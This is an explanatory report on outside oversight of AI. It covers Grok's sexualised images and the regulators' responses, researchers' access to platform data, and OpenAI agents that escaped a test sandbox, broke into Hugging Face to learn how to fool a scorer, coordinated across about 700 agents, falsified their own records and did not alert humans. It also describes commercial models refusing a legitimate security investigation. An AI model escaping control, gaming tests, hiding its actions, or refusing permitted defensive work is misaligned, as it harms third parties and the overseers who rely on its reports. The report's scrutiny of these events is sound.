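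The figure for children is less certain. CCDH found 101 sexualised images of likely children in its sample and scaled that up to about 23,000 for the whole period. Because the count is so small, sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000, and mistakes in judging age could widen it further. If CCDH had wrongly counted one image in a thousand in its sample as a sexualised image of a child, about 20 of the 101 would be errors. Hand checks reduce this risk, but small ones can still miss many errors. Bouchaud confirmed the main proportions on 100 images, which leaves a margin of error of about 10 percentage points.

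People who repeat a number tend to drop such qualifications. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, writes that Grok produced "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. CCDH's figure was a central estimate, not a minimum, and a court would have to decide whether each image met a legal definition of abuse material. Even so, no plausible correction makes the problem small, and the 30 images Bouchaud found by hand were enough to show that the safeguards had failed.

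None of the counts covered what users made in private on Grok's own website and app. Only xAI had those records.

### What X and the regulators did

The first response was a post on Grok's account. *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) quotes its admission of "lapses in safeguards". Because the chatbot writes the account's replies automatically, the post is poor evidence of what anyone at xAI knew or had decided. A spokesperson for X held users responsible and promised that X would remove illegal content and suspend the accounts of people who made it.

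On 8 January X limited image creation through the Grok account to paying users, which sharply reduced the number of images. On 14 January it said the account would also stop producing pictures of real people in bikinis or similar clothing. Both changes came before the two large estimates, so those estimates cannot have caused them. The earlier counts by Bouchaud and Oh may have helped, but so may the victims' complaints, the press coverage and the questions governments had already started asking, and nobody outside the company can tell how much each mattered.

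Outsiders then tested the new restrictions. AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) reports that the share of such images on X had dropped below 10% by 13–14 January. But the group and *Wired* found that Grok's website and app still produced far more explicit pictures than the X account did, including full nudity. Conger and colleagues also found that the restrictions did not extend to the website or app. On 19 January AI Forensics was still finding images of people who appeared to be minors, which it reported to French regulators.

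In Britain, the Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that finds and reports child sexual abuse material, said that Grok was producing sexualised images of adults and children. According to PoliticsHome's *Ofcom Launches Formal Investigation Into X Over Alleged Grok Sexualised Imagery*, the communications regulator, Ofcom, made a quick initial assessment after those reports. On 12 January Ofcom (2026) opened a formal investigation under the Online Safety Act. Three days later it welcomed X's new restrictions but continued the investigation to find out what had gone wrong.

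The European Commission, which enforces the EU's Digital Services Act against the largest platforms, opened its own case on 26 January. The main questions are whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to its platform, and whether it should have submitted a special risk report before doing so (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026).

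Other governments acted more bluntly. Simmons & Simmons' *Grok, generative AI and the UK Online Safety Act* lists a formal notice from the Indian government, a criminal investigation in France, and decisions by Indonesia and Malaysia to block Grok. A government can block a service with little evidence about the company's internal workings, but may need a great deal to find that the company failed in its duties.

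The two European investigations have moved slowly. Ofcom has narrowed its case to X's duties on illegal content, dropping for now the question of whether children could see pornography. According to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company*, the next formal step is a provisional notice, if the evidence supports one, and X can reply to it. In an October 2026 update, Ofcom still referred to the matter as an investigation. In early December 2026, more than ten months after the Commission opened its case, Vergnolle still treated the outcome as undecided.

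Vergnolle's research shows that regulators can examine more than the people who counted images could. The Digital Services Act requires X to assess the risks of its service every year. X did not mention Grok in any of its three reports, and in one it classified the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that Grok is either part of X or a system related to it, so X had to include it. She also cites a *Washington Post* report, based on internal documents, that Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025, which prompting Grok could not have revealed.

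An EU ban on AI tools that undress people took effect in the same week under the AI Act, which also gives the Commission powers over AI models. Vergnolle asks whether Europe needed another rule or should have enforced the ones it had. The Grok case gives her doubt some support, because outsiders had documented the harm within days but a decision was still missing afterwards. The ban could still speed up later cases if it spares regulators a long argument about whether a company assessed its risks properly.

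### Legal risk for testers

X threatened to treat people who asked Grok for illegal material just like people who uploaded it, according to a spokesperson quoted by TechSpot. The threat had no stated exception for research, although a journalist testing whether the new safeguards worked would have to type much the same request as an abuser.

People who test AI products from outside risk losing their accounts or facing legal action. Many companies' terms of service forbid attempts to get round safeguards, and a company can close a tester's account without going to court. In the United States, testers also worry about the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an anti-hacking law that punishes unauthorised access to computers. Collecting public posts automatically can also lead to a lawsuit, which can take a small organisation years and a good deal of money to fight, even if it wins. Musk's company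 sued CCDH in 2023 over how it had gathered data showing a rise in hate speech on X. A court dismissed the case, but Conger and colleagues noted that an appeal was still pending in January 2026, when CCDH published its count of Grok's images.

In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed that companies promise not to sue people who test in good faith and disclose their findings responsibly. Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. Longpre and colleagues also want companies to stop closing these people's accounts, because researchers cannot test without an account, even if they are safe from lawsuits. Universities or other independent bodies could decide who qualifies, so that companies would not choose their own critics. Hundreds of people, many of them AI researchers, signed an open letter in support.

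Adoption has been partial and voluntary. Several AI companies already promised not to sue people who reported conventional security holes, but those promises often did not cover tests of what a model writes or draws. OpenAI extended its promise to academic research on model safety after seeing a draft of the proposal, although Longpre and colleagues thought the promise's scope was still unclear. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs reward schemes for reporting security flaws, published a standard promise for AI testing that other companies can adopt. In October 2024 the Librarian of Congress, advised by the US Copyright Office, refused to exempt AI safety research from the law against breaking digital locks. The office reasoned that the researchers' real obstacles were account bans and terms of service, which an exemption would not remove.

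Attackers might call themselves researchers. A promise not to sue is fairly safe against this, because a company or a court can later examine what the person did. Someone who sold a working attack, or kept the pictures, was not acting in good faith. The promise also binds only the company, so it doesn't limit police or victims. Protecting accounts is riskier, since an abuser who claims to be testing could go on causing harm while the company investigates. Checking applicants in advance would reduce that risk, but it favours people with university backing over a freelance reporter or a tenants' group.

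Good faith doesn't make every test acceptable either. Having Grok undress a stranger harms that person whatever the tester's motive, so testers should use pictures of people who have agreed. Ordinary testers usually have no lawful way to try prompts for sexual images of children. Researchers can avoid creating new images by counting those a system has already posted, but if they collect them, they still have to be careful about what they keep and share. AI Forensics documented the worst images but did not publish them.

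### The European right to platform data

Article 40 of the Digital Services Act gives researchers a legal claim to some of the data they would otherwise have to scrape or buy. It applies to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and the research must concern "systemic" risks, such as the spread of illegal content or gender-based violence. It can cover data on what an AI model does on a platform like X, but it gives no general right to examine AI models.

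The article provides two routes to data. Under paragraph 12, qualifying researchers, including those at non-profits, can apply directly to a platform, which must give them access to data that is already public. Under paragraph 4, researchers vetted by a national regulator can get internal data that is not public. The second route is much newer. The European Commission set out the detailed rules in July 2025 (*Commission adopts delegated act on data access under the Digital Services Act*, 2025) and met with platforms the following May to get the first requests started (*Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers*, 2026).

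X had used its control over the first route to turn away people working on almost the same problem that Grok later made famous. In June 2025 AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin-based non-profit, asked X for public data to help it detect accounts promoting "nudify" apps, which produce fake nude pictures of real people. Marsh, in *Sexualized images on X*, says that X refused, saying the project had not shown a connection to systemic risks in the EU. Other applicants had received an identically worded refusal. AlgorithmWatch complained and got no answer. Apple and Google gave it data from their app stores fairly easily, while Meta attached burdensome conditions. The data might not have prevented the Grok scandal, since AlgorithmWatch was looking for other tools, but the refusal shows that a right to data is of little use while the platform decides who has it.

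The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025, a few weeks before the surge in Grok images. *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access* (Bekavac and Palmieri, 2026) attributes €40 million of this to breaches of paragraph 12. The Commission had found that X read the eligibility rules too narrowly, handled applications badly, limited how much data researchers could get and for how long, and banned them by contract from collecting data themselves. X argued that some of the data was confidential, but it was selling equivalent access to anyone for $5,000 a month.

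In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan to fix this. The European Commission's *Commission accepts X's action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026) says X will screen applications faster, provide the data free of charge and change its terms to stop forbidding eligible researchers from scraping public data. X has six months, until mid-January 2027, to make these changes and must then submit an independent audit. The board of national regulators that advises the Commission had judged the plan insufficient, mainly because of the audit arrangements, but the Commission accepted it after clarifying several points.

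Approved researchers may still receive incomplete data. Bekavac and Palmieri tested the research services of Meta and TikTok during two election campaigns. They set up artificial accounts, recorded every post the accounts received, and then requested those posts from the services. Meta's minimum follower count alone excluded 49% of the Instagram posts. Between 18% and 23% of the TikTok posts became unavailable within weeks, often because TikTok had removed them for breaking its rules. TikTok also gave researchers only 32 of the 186 pieces of information that it sent to a user's browser. Across the two services, the missing information included labels marking content as AI-generated.

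These gaps would badly distort a study of something like the Grok images. The images that most clearly broke the rules would disappear from the data first, so a researcher who applied in February might conclude that little had happened in January. Bouchaud avoided the problem by collecting images while most were still online.

In its plan, X promises "appropriate volumes of data" but doesn't define "appropriate". It also removes a contractual ban on scraping, but makes no promise not to block scrapers by technical means. Bekavac and Palmieri therefore want the auditor to compare what researchers receive with what users see, as they did themselves. An auditor who checks only that X has an application form and a fee waiver would miss the kinds of omission they found at Meta and TikTok. X chooses its own auditor, and it has already replaced one that criticised its handling of systemic risks.

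## How Hugging Face investigated an AI attack with an open-weight model

Researchers who study X or TikTok from outside depend on records that the platform controls. In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for people to download. Unlike those researchers, Hugging Face could collect much of the evidence itself, but it needed an AI model that would help analyse it.

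An agent is an AI model that works through a long task by itself, running commands and reacting to the results. OpenAI was testing how well its agents could attack software, and had switched off some of their safeguards to measure their full ability. The agents were supposed to stay in an isolated test environment, but they found a way onto the internet, guessed that Hugging Face might store the answers to the test, and broke in to get them. Two models took part: GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released that month, and an unreleased research model that carried out most of the attack.

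*More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's finding that the only customer content the agents reached was five datasets that seemed to be connected with the test. OpenAI reported in August that the agents also took company credentials (passwords and access keys) and copied four private code repositories.

### Who noticed the attack, and when

Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's August technical report and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, wrote in the *Financial Times* that the company's first alerts came on 11 July. 鲍 summarised his article in Chinese in *被OpenAI的AI攻破之后，Hugging Face创始人刊文*.

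| Date in 2026 | OpenAI | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team sees agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet without permission | |
| 27 June | Staff trace an alert to a cyber test and let the test continue | |
| 5 July | Staff find that agents have taken over an internal software service, and shut it down | |
| 7 July | Cyber tests resume | |
| 11 July | | First alerts about the intrusion |
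| 13 July | | Last attacker action that it could recover |
| 16 July | | Announces the attack without knowing who was behind it |
| 17 July | Asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack affected OpenAI's data | |
| 19 July | A new alert starts an investigation | |
| 20 July | Finds Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored | Replies that it has already replaced two of them |
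| 21 July | Announces that its models were responsible | |

OpenAI therefore had warnings about its agents weeks before the break-in. But it says it learned of the break-in only from Hugging Face's announcement, and did not connect it with its own agents until 20 July, a week after the attack had ended. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that another team had seen the agents' messages to each other in May, but the leaders who handled the 5 July incident did not understand the importance of those messages. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

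Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, identifies the exchange on 20 July as the moment OpenAI realised what had happened. OpenAI had asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so because of the attack. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server in its evidence.

Most of the evidence about what OpenAI knew comes from OpenAI, but the company had little reason to invent such an embarrassing account. The account also fits what Reuters heard from people familiar with the investigation, who said OpenAI had noticed nothing until after someone notified the FBI, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026).

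OpenAI's first public statement, in July, was less clear. OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally". That is true of the alert on 19 July, but readers could not tell that the alert came six days after the agents' last recorded action at Hugging Face.

Hugging Face was not especially quick either. Its first alerts came on a Saturday, and the agents were still active on Monday. It has since changed its system so that serious alerts reach someone within minutes on any day of the week.

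### Why commercial models refused to help

Hugging Face's monitoring system, which used a language model to sort through security signals, flagged the intrusion. To find out what the agents had done, the team then had to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. At a minute each, that would take one person about seven 40-hour weeks.

The team first sent the material to frontier models through the providers' APIs. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests, which contained real attack commands and malicious code. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) later reported that the models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, and that they refused "a large part of that work".

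According to Hugging Face, the safeguards could not tell an investigator from an attacker. Both might paste in the same malicious code and ask what it does, and an attacker can also claim to be an investigator. A provider that can see only the request has to refuse some honest users or help some dishonest ones. Anthropic had a recent reason to be strict, because in June the American government had blocked distribution of Fable 5 and a related model after reports that someone had bypassed Fable's cyber safeguards.

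The AI researcher Andrew Ng's team had similar trouble. In *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security*, Ng writes that Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol refused the team's security requests, including one to scan a program called OpenWorker.

Hugging Face switched to GLM 5.2, an open-weight model that the Beijing company Z.ai had released in mid-June. According to Wolf, the team used a version extended by Nvidia and could set its own safeguards. Because the model ran on Hugging Face's own machines, no provider could block the team's requests.

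The team used AI agents to go through the log, reconstruct the order of events, list the credentials the attacker had touched and separate real damage from decoys. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of the usual days. Its fuller report of 27 July covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, grouped into about 6,280 clusters. The attacking agents had encrypted many of their commands, and GLM 5.2 helped decipher most of them.

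The team also needed records of what the agents had done. The agents had run the attack from a hijacked server outside Hugging Face, and the team recovered some of their logs from that server while stopping the intrusion. The team relied on those logs to reconstruct the attack, matching them against Hugging Face's own.

Keeping the work in-house also kept sensitive material off another company's systems during a security emergency, since the logs included references to stolen credentials. Hugging Face did not yet know whose model had attacked it, so any AI company that received the logs might have been the one responsible.

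### What the public learned from each company

On 16 July Hugging Face announced that an AI agent had carried out an intrusion from start to finish, and described how the agent had got in and what it had reached. Hugging Face could not say who was responsible, but suggested that the attacker had either got round the safeguards on a commercial model or used an open-weight model without any. Both guesses were wrong, since the attack came from a company's internal test. The OpenAI server name in Hugging Face's evidence might eventually have led it to the source, but it is unclear when the team found the name or understood what it meant.

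OpenAI identified the culprit and the motive five days later. Hugging Face's report of 27 July also describes the attack as an attempt to cheat on a test, but OpenAI had already said so by then and was contributing to the investigation.

Some facts could only have come from OpenAI, such as the warnings in May, June and early July. OpenAI also disclosed that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks (22%). Those tasks made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other, which suggests that agents stuck on very hard or impossible problems drove much of the attack. OpenAI found that the agents had used four accounts on other companies' services during the incident. The account owners might never have found this out themselves. OpenAI also asked METR and Redwood Research, two outside evaluators, to study the models' behaviour.

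Hugging Face's investigation gave outsiders something to compare with OpenAI's account. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* noted that the two companies' first descriptions of the attack differed materially, and that OpenAI had not said what data its agents took or how long they had access. *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) contrasted Hugging Face's 23-page report with the seven bullet points OpenAI published a day later, and quoted Helen Toner, head of a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, calling for "far more details". OpenAI published its full report on 26 August. It had promised more information from the start, so outside pressure was probably not the only reason.

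The Record said it was unclear whether OpenAI would have identified the attack if Hugging Face had not turned to an open-weight model. OpenAI's later report suggests that it would have, because the alert on 19 July came from the agents' activity on OpenAI's own systems, and OpenAI's staff found the Hugging Face credentials on their own. But without Hugging Face's investigation, OpenAI could have had more control over what the public heard. Hugging Face had already published its findings and reported the attack to law enforcement, which would have made it much harder for OpenAI to settle the matter privately.

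It is less clear that OpenAI faced consequences from anyone with power over it. The company stopped the test, locked away the research model and tightened its security, but it chose those measures itself. Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent. Schneier, a security expert, asked why nobody was charging OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which also worries outsiders who test AI products in good faith.

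### A model of one's own or trusted access

Delangue concluded that defenders need open models, which "let us do that work without asking anyone's permission" (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*). David Sacks, the Trump administration's former AI adviser, went further and argued that American companies had no reason to limit their models on tasks that Chinese models would do anyway. One blocked investigation cannot establish that. It shows that safeguards can hinder defenders, but Sacks would also need to know how many attacks safeguards prevent, including attacks by people who lack the skill or hardware to run a large open-weight model.

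In its own written advice, Hugging Face more modestly told defenders to choose and check a capable model before an emergency and have it ready on their own machines. It added that this was "not an argument against safety measures" on commercial models. *When Guardrails Go Wrong*, from Ng's newsletter, similarly accepts that models should refuse clearly criminal requests.

Hugging Face has a commercial interest in this advice, because its business is built around open models. Nvidia, whose chips run many of them, has since bought the company. Attackers can use open models too. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reports that in July the platform hosted more than 6,500 models labeled as having had their safeguards removed.

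As a different remedy, OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to its trusted access programme for cybersecurity and urged other defenders to apply. Investigators with such access can use a stronger model without buying hardware. That could help with work on malicious code if the best open-weight model isn't good enough.

The incident did not test this remedy, because Hugging Face got access only after it had published its first findings. OpenAI and Anthropic already had such programmes in June, according to *Cybersecurity researchers aren't happy about the guardrails on Anthropic's Fable*, but users had to apply and wait for approval. ORF Middle East's *The Hugging Face Hack* objects that only a few hundred organisations have access to the most capable American models for this work, and that nobody compiling such a list can predict who will be attacked next. Yadav, in *Why OpenAI's Hugging Face Hack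 is Part of a Wider Problem*, gives the example of a hospital in Nairobi or Jakarta, which would have to defend itself with publicly available tools. In an emergency, companies could approve victims within hours, but an attacker could pose as a victim, and staff would have little time to check.

The problem is harder when the provider is the party under investigation. Suppose Hugging Face had already had trusted access in July and had used an OpenAI model to analyse the logs. Neither company would have known at first that OpenAI was supplying the tool for an investigation of itself. Depending on the contract, OpenAI's staff might have been able to read the requests and learn what Hugging Face had found. An automatic system might also have suspended the account, since requests full of attack code look like abuse. Even if neither happened, readers of the findings would have had reason to ask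 whether the model was biased in its analysis of OpenAI's role.

OpenAI cooperated once it knew, and there is no sign that it would have obstructed Hugging Face. But an investigator shouldn't have to rely on the suspect's goodwill. Using a competitor's model would reduce the conflict of interest, although a competitor may gain from a damaging finding. Hugging Face also didn't know in the first days which company to avoid. A contract could forbid the provider to read the investigator's requests or withdraw access during an investigation, but the investigator would find it hard to check that the provider wasn't reading the requests.

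Running an open-weight model on the investigator's own machines avoids most of these problems. Z.ai could not have watched Hugging Face's work or cut it off, even if the attack had come from Z.ai. Z.ai could have trained the model to favour the company, but an investigator can repeat the analysis with a second model and check important findings against the raw logs. Trusted access is therefore more useful to anyone who may have to investigate AI companies as an addition to a model they run themselves than as a replacement for one.

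### Could a regulator or newsroom do the same?

Hugging Face is a poor guide to what most public bodies and newspapers could do, because its staff work with open models every day and it had machines that could run a very large one. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), GLM 5.2 has about 753 billion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. At one byte per parameter, the weights alone take up about 750 gigabytes of memory. Compressing them to half a byte each would reduce that to about 375 gigabytes, still many times what an ordinary office computer has.

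A regulator could rent the machines, but sending its evidence to a cloud company would lose part of the benefit of working in-house. It might also face political obstacles. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* reported in July that the Trump administration was considering a ban on open-source models, and even without a ban, a government agency may be unwilling to rely on a Chinese model.

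The bigger difference is that Hugging Face, as the victim, had evidence in its own systems and could examine it without asking anyone. A newspaper with the same model would have had only the companies' public statements to analyse. A regulator might have been able to demand the logs, but only if it had the legal power and knew there was something to ask for.

Most oversight work is also less likely to trigger a refusal. A commercial model will normally summarise public contracts or council minutes, and a much smaller open-weight model may be able to as well. Refusals are a bigger problem for bodies whose evidence looks dangerous, such as a cybercrime unit or an agency that investigates weapons trafficking. The confidentiality argument applies more widely. A reporter with leaked documents has as much reason as Hugging Face did to keep evidence off an AI company's servers, especially if the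 documents are about that company.

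## The six-day outside investigation at OpenAI

Hugging Face had only part of the evidence about the attack. OpenAI held the rest, including the agents' messages to each other and the reasoning they wrote down as they worked. In late July, OpenAI let three outsiders study some of that material: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a non-profit that evaluates the risks of frontier models, and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research. They published their findings on 26 August, the same day OpenAI published its own report.

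### The terms

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the terms of the investigation, which OpenAI had agreed at the start to let the investigators disclose. OpenAI chose the period covered, 26 June to 13 July. Its reasons were that a model first gained administrator control of an internal software service on 26 June, and that the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face came on 13 July. Almost all the evidence dated from 7 July or later.

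Within those dates, the investigators could address seven questions:

1. Which models took part, and did OpenAI use them for anything besides testing?
2. What instructions did the agents have?
3. What did the agents do, and in what order?
4. What was their reasoning, and how did it change?
5. Did they take steps to conceal their actions?
6. Did they work together, and how?
7. Did the test itself contribute to the bad behaviour?

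The first six resemble questions METR proposed for such investigations in a blog post the day before the agreement. OpenAI asked for the seventh. The question is fair, but its answer could shift some of the blame from the models to the test. The answer was yes, because the test's creators estimate that 30–40% of its targets are impossible to break into in the required way, and agents given impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat.

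The agreement left out three more of METR's questions: whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how their training had produced the behaviour. It also excluded OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the security breach, and the company's own investigation and plans to prevent a repeat.

The investigators worked at OpenAI's offices. They could ask for data but could not search the company's systems. They also spoke to nine researchers in some depth. They could use GPT-5.6 Sol but not the unreleased research model, which accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI said it had also blocked its own researchers from using that model. METR took no payment, in line with its usual policy, but accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000.

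OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report apart from the general scope and terms. In principle, this gave it very broad editorial control, because almost everything the investigators saw was non-public. OpenAI used it to cut details of how it had trained the research model and to limit direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30, down from more than 100 in the private version. The two sides agreed on wording to mark the cuts, and the investigators state that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions.

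### From 80 transcripts to 1,300

The original plan was a single two-day visit. When the investigators arrived on the evening of 29 July, OpenAI gave them about 80 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and written reasoning, and part of the message board the agents had used to communicate. After the investigators asked for more, OpenAI supplied about 200 additional transcripts and, late on the last day, all 1.2 million of the agents' entries on the board.

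OpenAI had found these roughly 285 transcripts by searching for signs of particular steps in the break-in. This is a sensible way to look for an attack, but it favours steps the searcher already knows about. The investigators wrote in their first draft that they could not draw confident conclusions. On 3 August they proposed a broader set of data. OpenAI replied that assembling it would take much longer, and invited them back to spend more time on the data they already had.

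During the second visit, on 5 and 6 August, the investigators checked how much was missing from the transcripts. They drew 100 messages at random from the board, 15 of which concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and searched the transcripts for the agent that had written each one. They found the agent for only three of the 15. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts held roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

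OpenAI then invited the investigators back for 15 and 16 August and gave them 1,196 more transcripts, selected by a simple search for agents that had used the main message board. This brought the total to about 1,300. The investigators sampled another 100 messages and traced 93 to the exact action that produced them and six more to a probable author. With one miss in 100, the true coverage could be anywhere from about 95% to nearly 100%. Because many transcripts had gaps, the investigators estimated that they could read a bit over 90% of the activity.

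The larger set changed the findings considerably. After the second visit, the investigators were still unsure how sophisticated the agents' cooperation had been. Once they could see who had written and read each message, they could reconstruct joint projects involving hundreds of agents. They learned that a name they had taken for a phase of one project belonged to an agent that had assigned hundreds of tasks to others. They also found that some agents had falsified parts of their own records, which an earlier search for deception had missed.

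If the investigation had ended on 31 July, the public would probably have learned little about how the agents organised themselves. OpenAI deserves some credit for handing over more, since nobody could have forced it to, but it did so only after the outsiders had shown how much was missing.

### What the public learned

Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. The scale surprised many people. Earlier accounts had described one or two agents, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

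The investigators also corrected the usual explanation for the attack, that the agents wanted the answers to the test. Wijk and colleagues found that within hours of discovering each other, the agents had worked out how to produce the answers. They expected the test's automatic scorer to check how they had got those answers, and most of them attacked Hugging Face to learn more about the scorer so that they could fool it. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check. Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* acknowledges that the publication had repeated the old explanation since the attack.

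The correction changes which safeguards would help. Storing answers more securely could have reduced the danger if the agents' goal had been to get them, but it would not have stopped agents that already had the answers and were trying to look honest.

Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, pointed out that OpenAI's report left out the examples of agents' messages that its staff had shown at the Black Hat security conference earlier in August. The outside report quoted both the agents' messages and their reasoning. Agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task or unethical, then joined in because their peers were doing it and the results might help everyone. A search of the transcripts found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none of those agents did. One agent vetoed a plan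 to email a real person because it would be social engineering, or tricking people into giving access. The same agent had found the Hugging Face credentials and shared them with the others.

The investigators could not explain why many agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment around the start of 12 July. Activity against Hugging Face then fell sharply. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI’s reports on its AI agents’ attack on Hugging Face*, reports that OpenAI had probably ended their tests without realising what the agents were doing. If so, luck did much to limit the damage. OpenAI's system records might show why the agents stopped, but the investigators could not search them.

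### Relying on OpenAI's model to read the evidence

Three people could not have read all 1,300 transcripts themselves, because many ran to millions of tokens. If the average was two million tokens, or about 1.5 million words, one person reading 250 words a minute would need about 65 working years to read them all.

The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. These agents searched the transcripts, wrote summaries and picked out passages for the humans to check. OpenAI's cybersecurity safeguards caused problems, much as commercial safeguards had for Hugging Face, until OpenAI let the investigators use the model without them. OpenAI also raised their usage limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute.

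The agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, and the investigators could check only parts of it. One agent left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. Wijk and colleagues expect that other errors remain.

The investigators also noticed that GPT-5.6 Sol tended to take the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an attacking agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code under a harmless-looking description. The model's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators then had a second copy of the model review the case, and it suggested that the first had made the behaviour sound too alarming.

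A more troubling possibility is that GPT-5.6 Sol lied in its analysis. The model had taken part in the attack, as about 5% of the agents, and had cooperated with other agents in work it knew was forbidden. The investigators saw no sign of lying, but they were not confident they would have caught it.

These doubts affect some findings more than others. A simple program can count messages, so a biased reader could hardly have distorted the total. The finding that almost no agent considered telling a human is weaker, because it depends on the model detecting a few sentences among perhaps two billion words. If the model missed such a sentence, the result would look the same as if no agent had written it. The model's search for falsified records found 96 affected transcripts, about 7% of the total, but the investigators knew of several cases it had missed. All the falsification they saw was small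 in scale.

Albergotti (2026) argues in *Humans can’t fight AI with AI* that the investigation was a real test of whether people can use AI to counter rogue AI, and that the approach fell short. That conclusion seems too sweeping, because Wijk and colleagues say they could not have done a similar investigation in the time available without AI, although they trust the results less than those of simpler cases they could investigate by hand. A model from another developer might have exposed some of the bias. To use one, OpenAI would have had to send confidential transcripts to a competitor or run an open-weight model on its own machines, as Hugging Face had done.

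### How independent the investigation was

Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, thought OpenAI's terms had made a truly independent investigation impossible. He compared it to investigating a plane crash after the wreckage is gone, with a few days to read thousands of pages of logs (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*). Democratic Representative Greg Casar wrote to OpenAI that he was "deeply concerned about the limited scope".

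The comparison with missing wreckage is only partly fair. Kahn asks why OpenAI failed to preserve about 10% of the logs. Wijk and colleagues, who estimated that gap, attribute it partly to technical resets that erased parts of an agent's recent history, and don't know why some transcripts ended early. They found no sign that OpenAI had removed anything from the transcripts. OpenAI did cut off access to the research model, which is a more serious obstacle to finding out why it behaved as it did. OpenAI had good safety reasons for taking the model out of use, but could have let the investigators prompt it under secure conditions.

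David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal and Mila, objected to METR's relationship with OpenAI. METR can study OpenAI's unreleased models only when OpenAI gives it access, so it has to consider how much criticism the company will tolerate. Krueger wanted dozens of people from organisations that were not cultivating a relationship with OpenAI to investigate, with as much time and access as they needed.

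The investigators concede part of this in a footnote. METR's work depends on good relations with companies, they write, and they knew a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents. They say these considerations "impacted judgment calls we made while navigating the drafting ...", but they stand by their substantive conclusions on the seven questions. They also praise OpenAI's staff for answering questions openly at a busy time and call the investigation an excellent precedent.

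It is hard to tell how much the pressure mattered, because readers cannot see the earlier drafts. OpenAI commented on several of them, and in response the investigators corrected errors and changed the structure, emphasis and tone. But the published version was still unflattering to OpenAI, and the investigators shared their more alarming opinions publicly. Cotra wrote in a personal newsletter, quoted by Platformer, that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover".

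The fear of losing access may also have been exaggerated. METR did another independent assessment, at Anthropic, in October 2026, so at least one large developer was still willing to let it in. But that assessment examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and a company may be more willing to let outsiders study that than investigate an embarrassing accident.

OpenAI probably influenced the investigators' report more by limiting its scope than by editing its findings. Between 13 and 19 July, OpenAI's agents gained control of part of the company's research infrastructure. The agreed dates kept the investigators from studying this, so the public has only the account in OpenAI's own report of what may have been the most dangerous part of the incident.

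### What others found outside the agreed scope

Less than two weeks after the two reports came out, the public learned of another episode. For about two months, AI agents had used DseWiki, a largely dormant German-language programming wiki, to exchange advice on cheating and hiding their behaviour. The Nightingale collective, a group of independent researchers, found more than 15,000 edits by these agents. About half the accounts had names referring to OpenAI, and the activity stopped abruptly after visits from people or organisations linked to the company.

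OpenAI confirmed the episode only after Reuters reported it. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone and argued that the AI industry had no standard for disclosing such incidents. Researchers soon found signs of similar activity on at least 12 more websites (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*).

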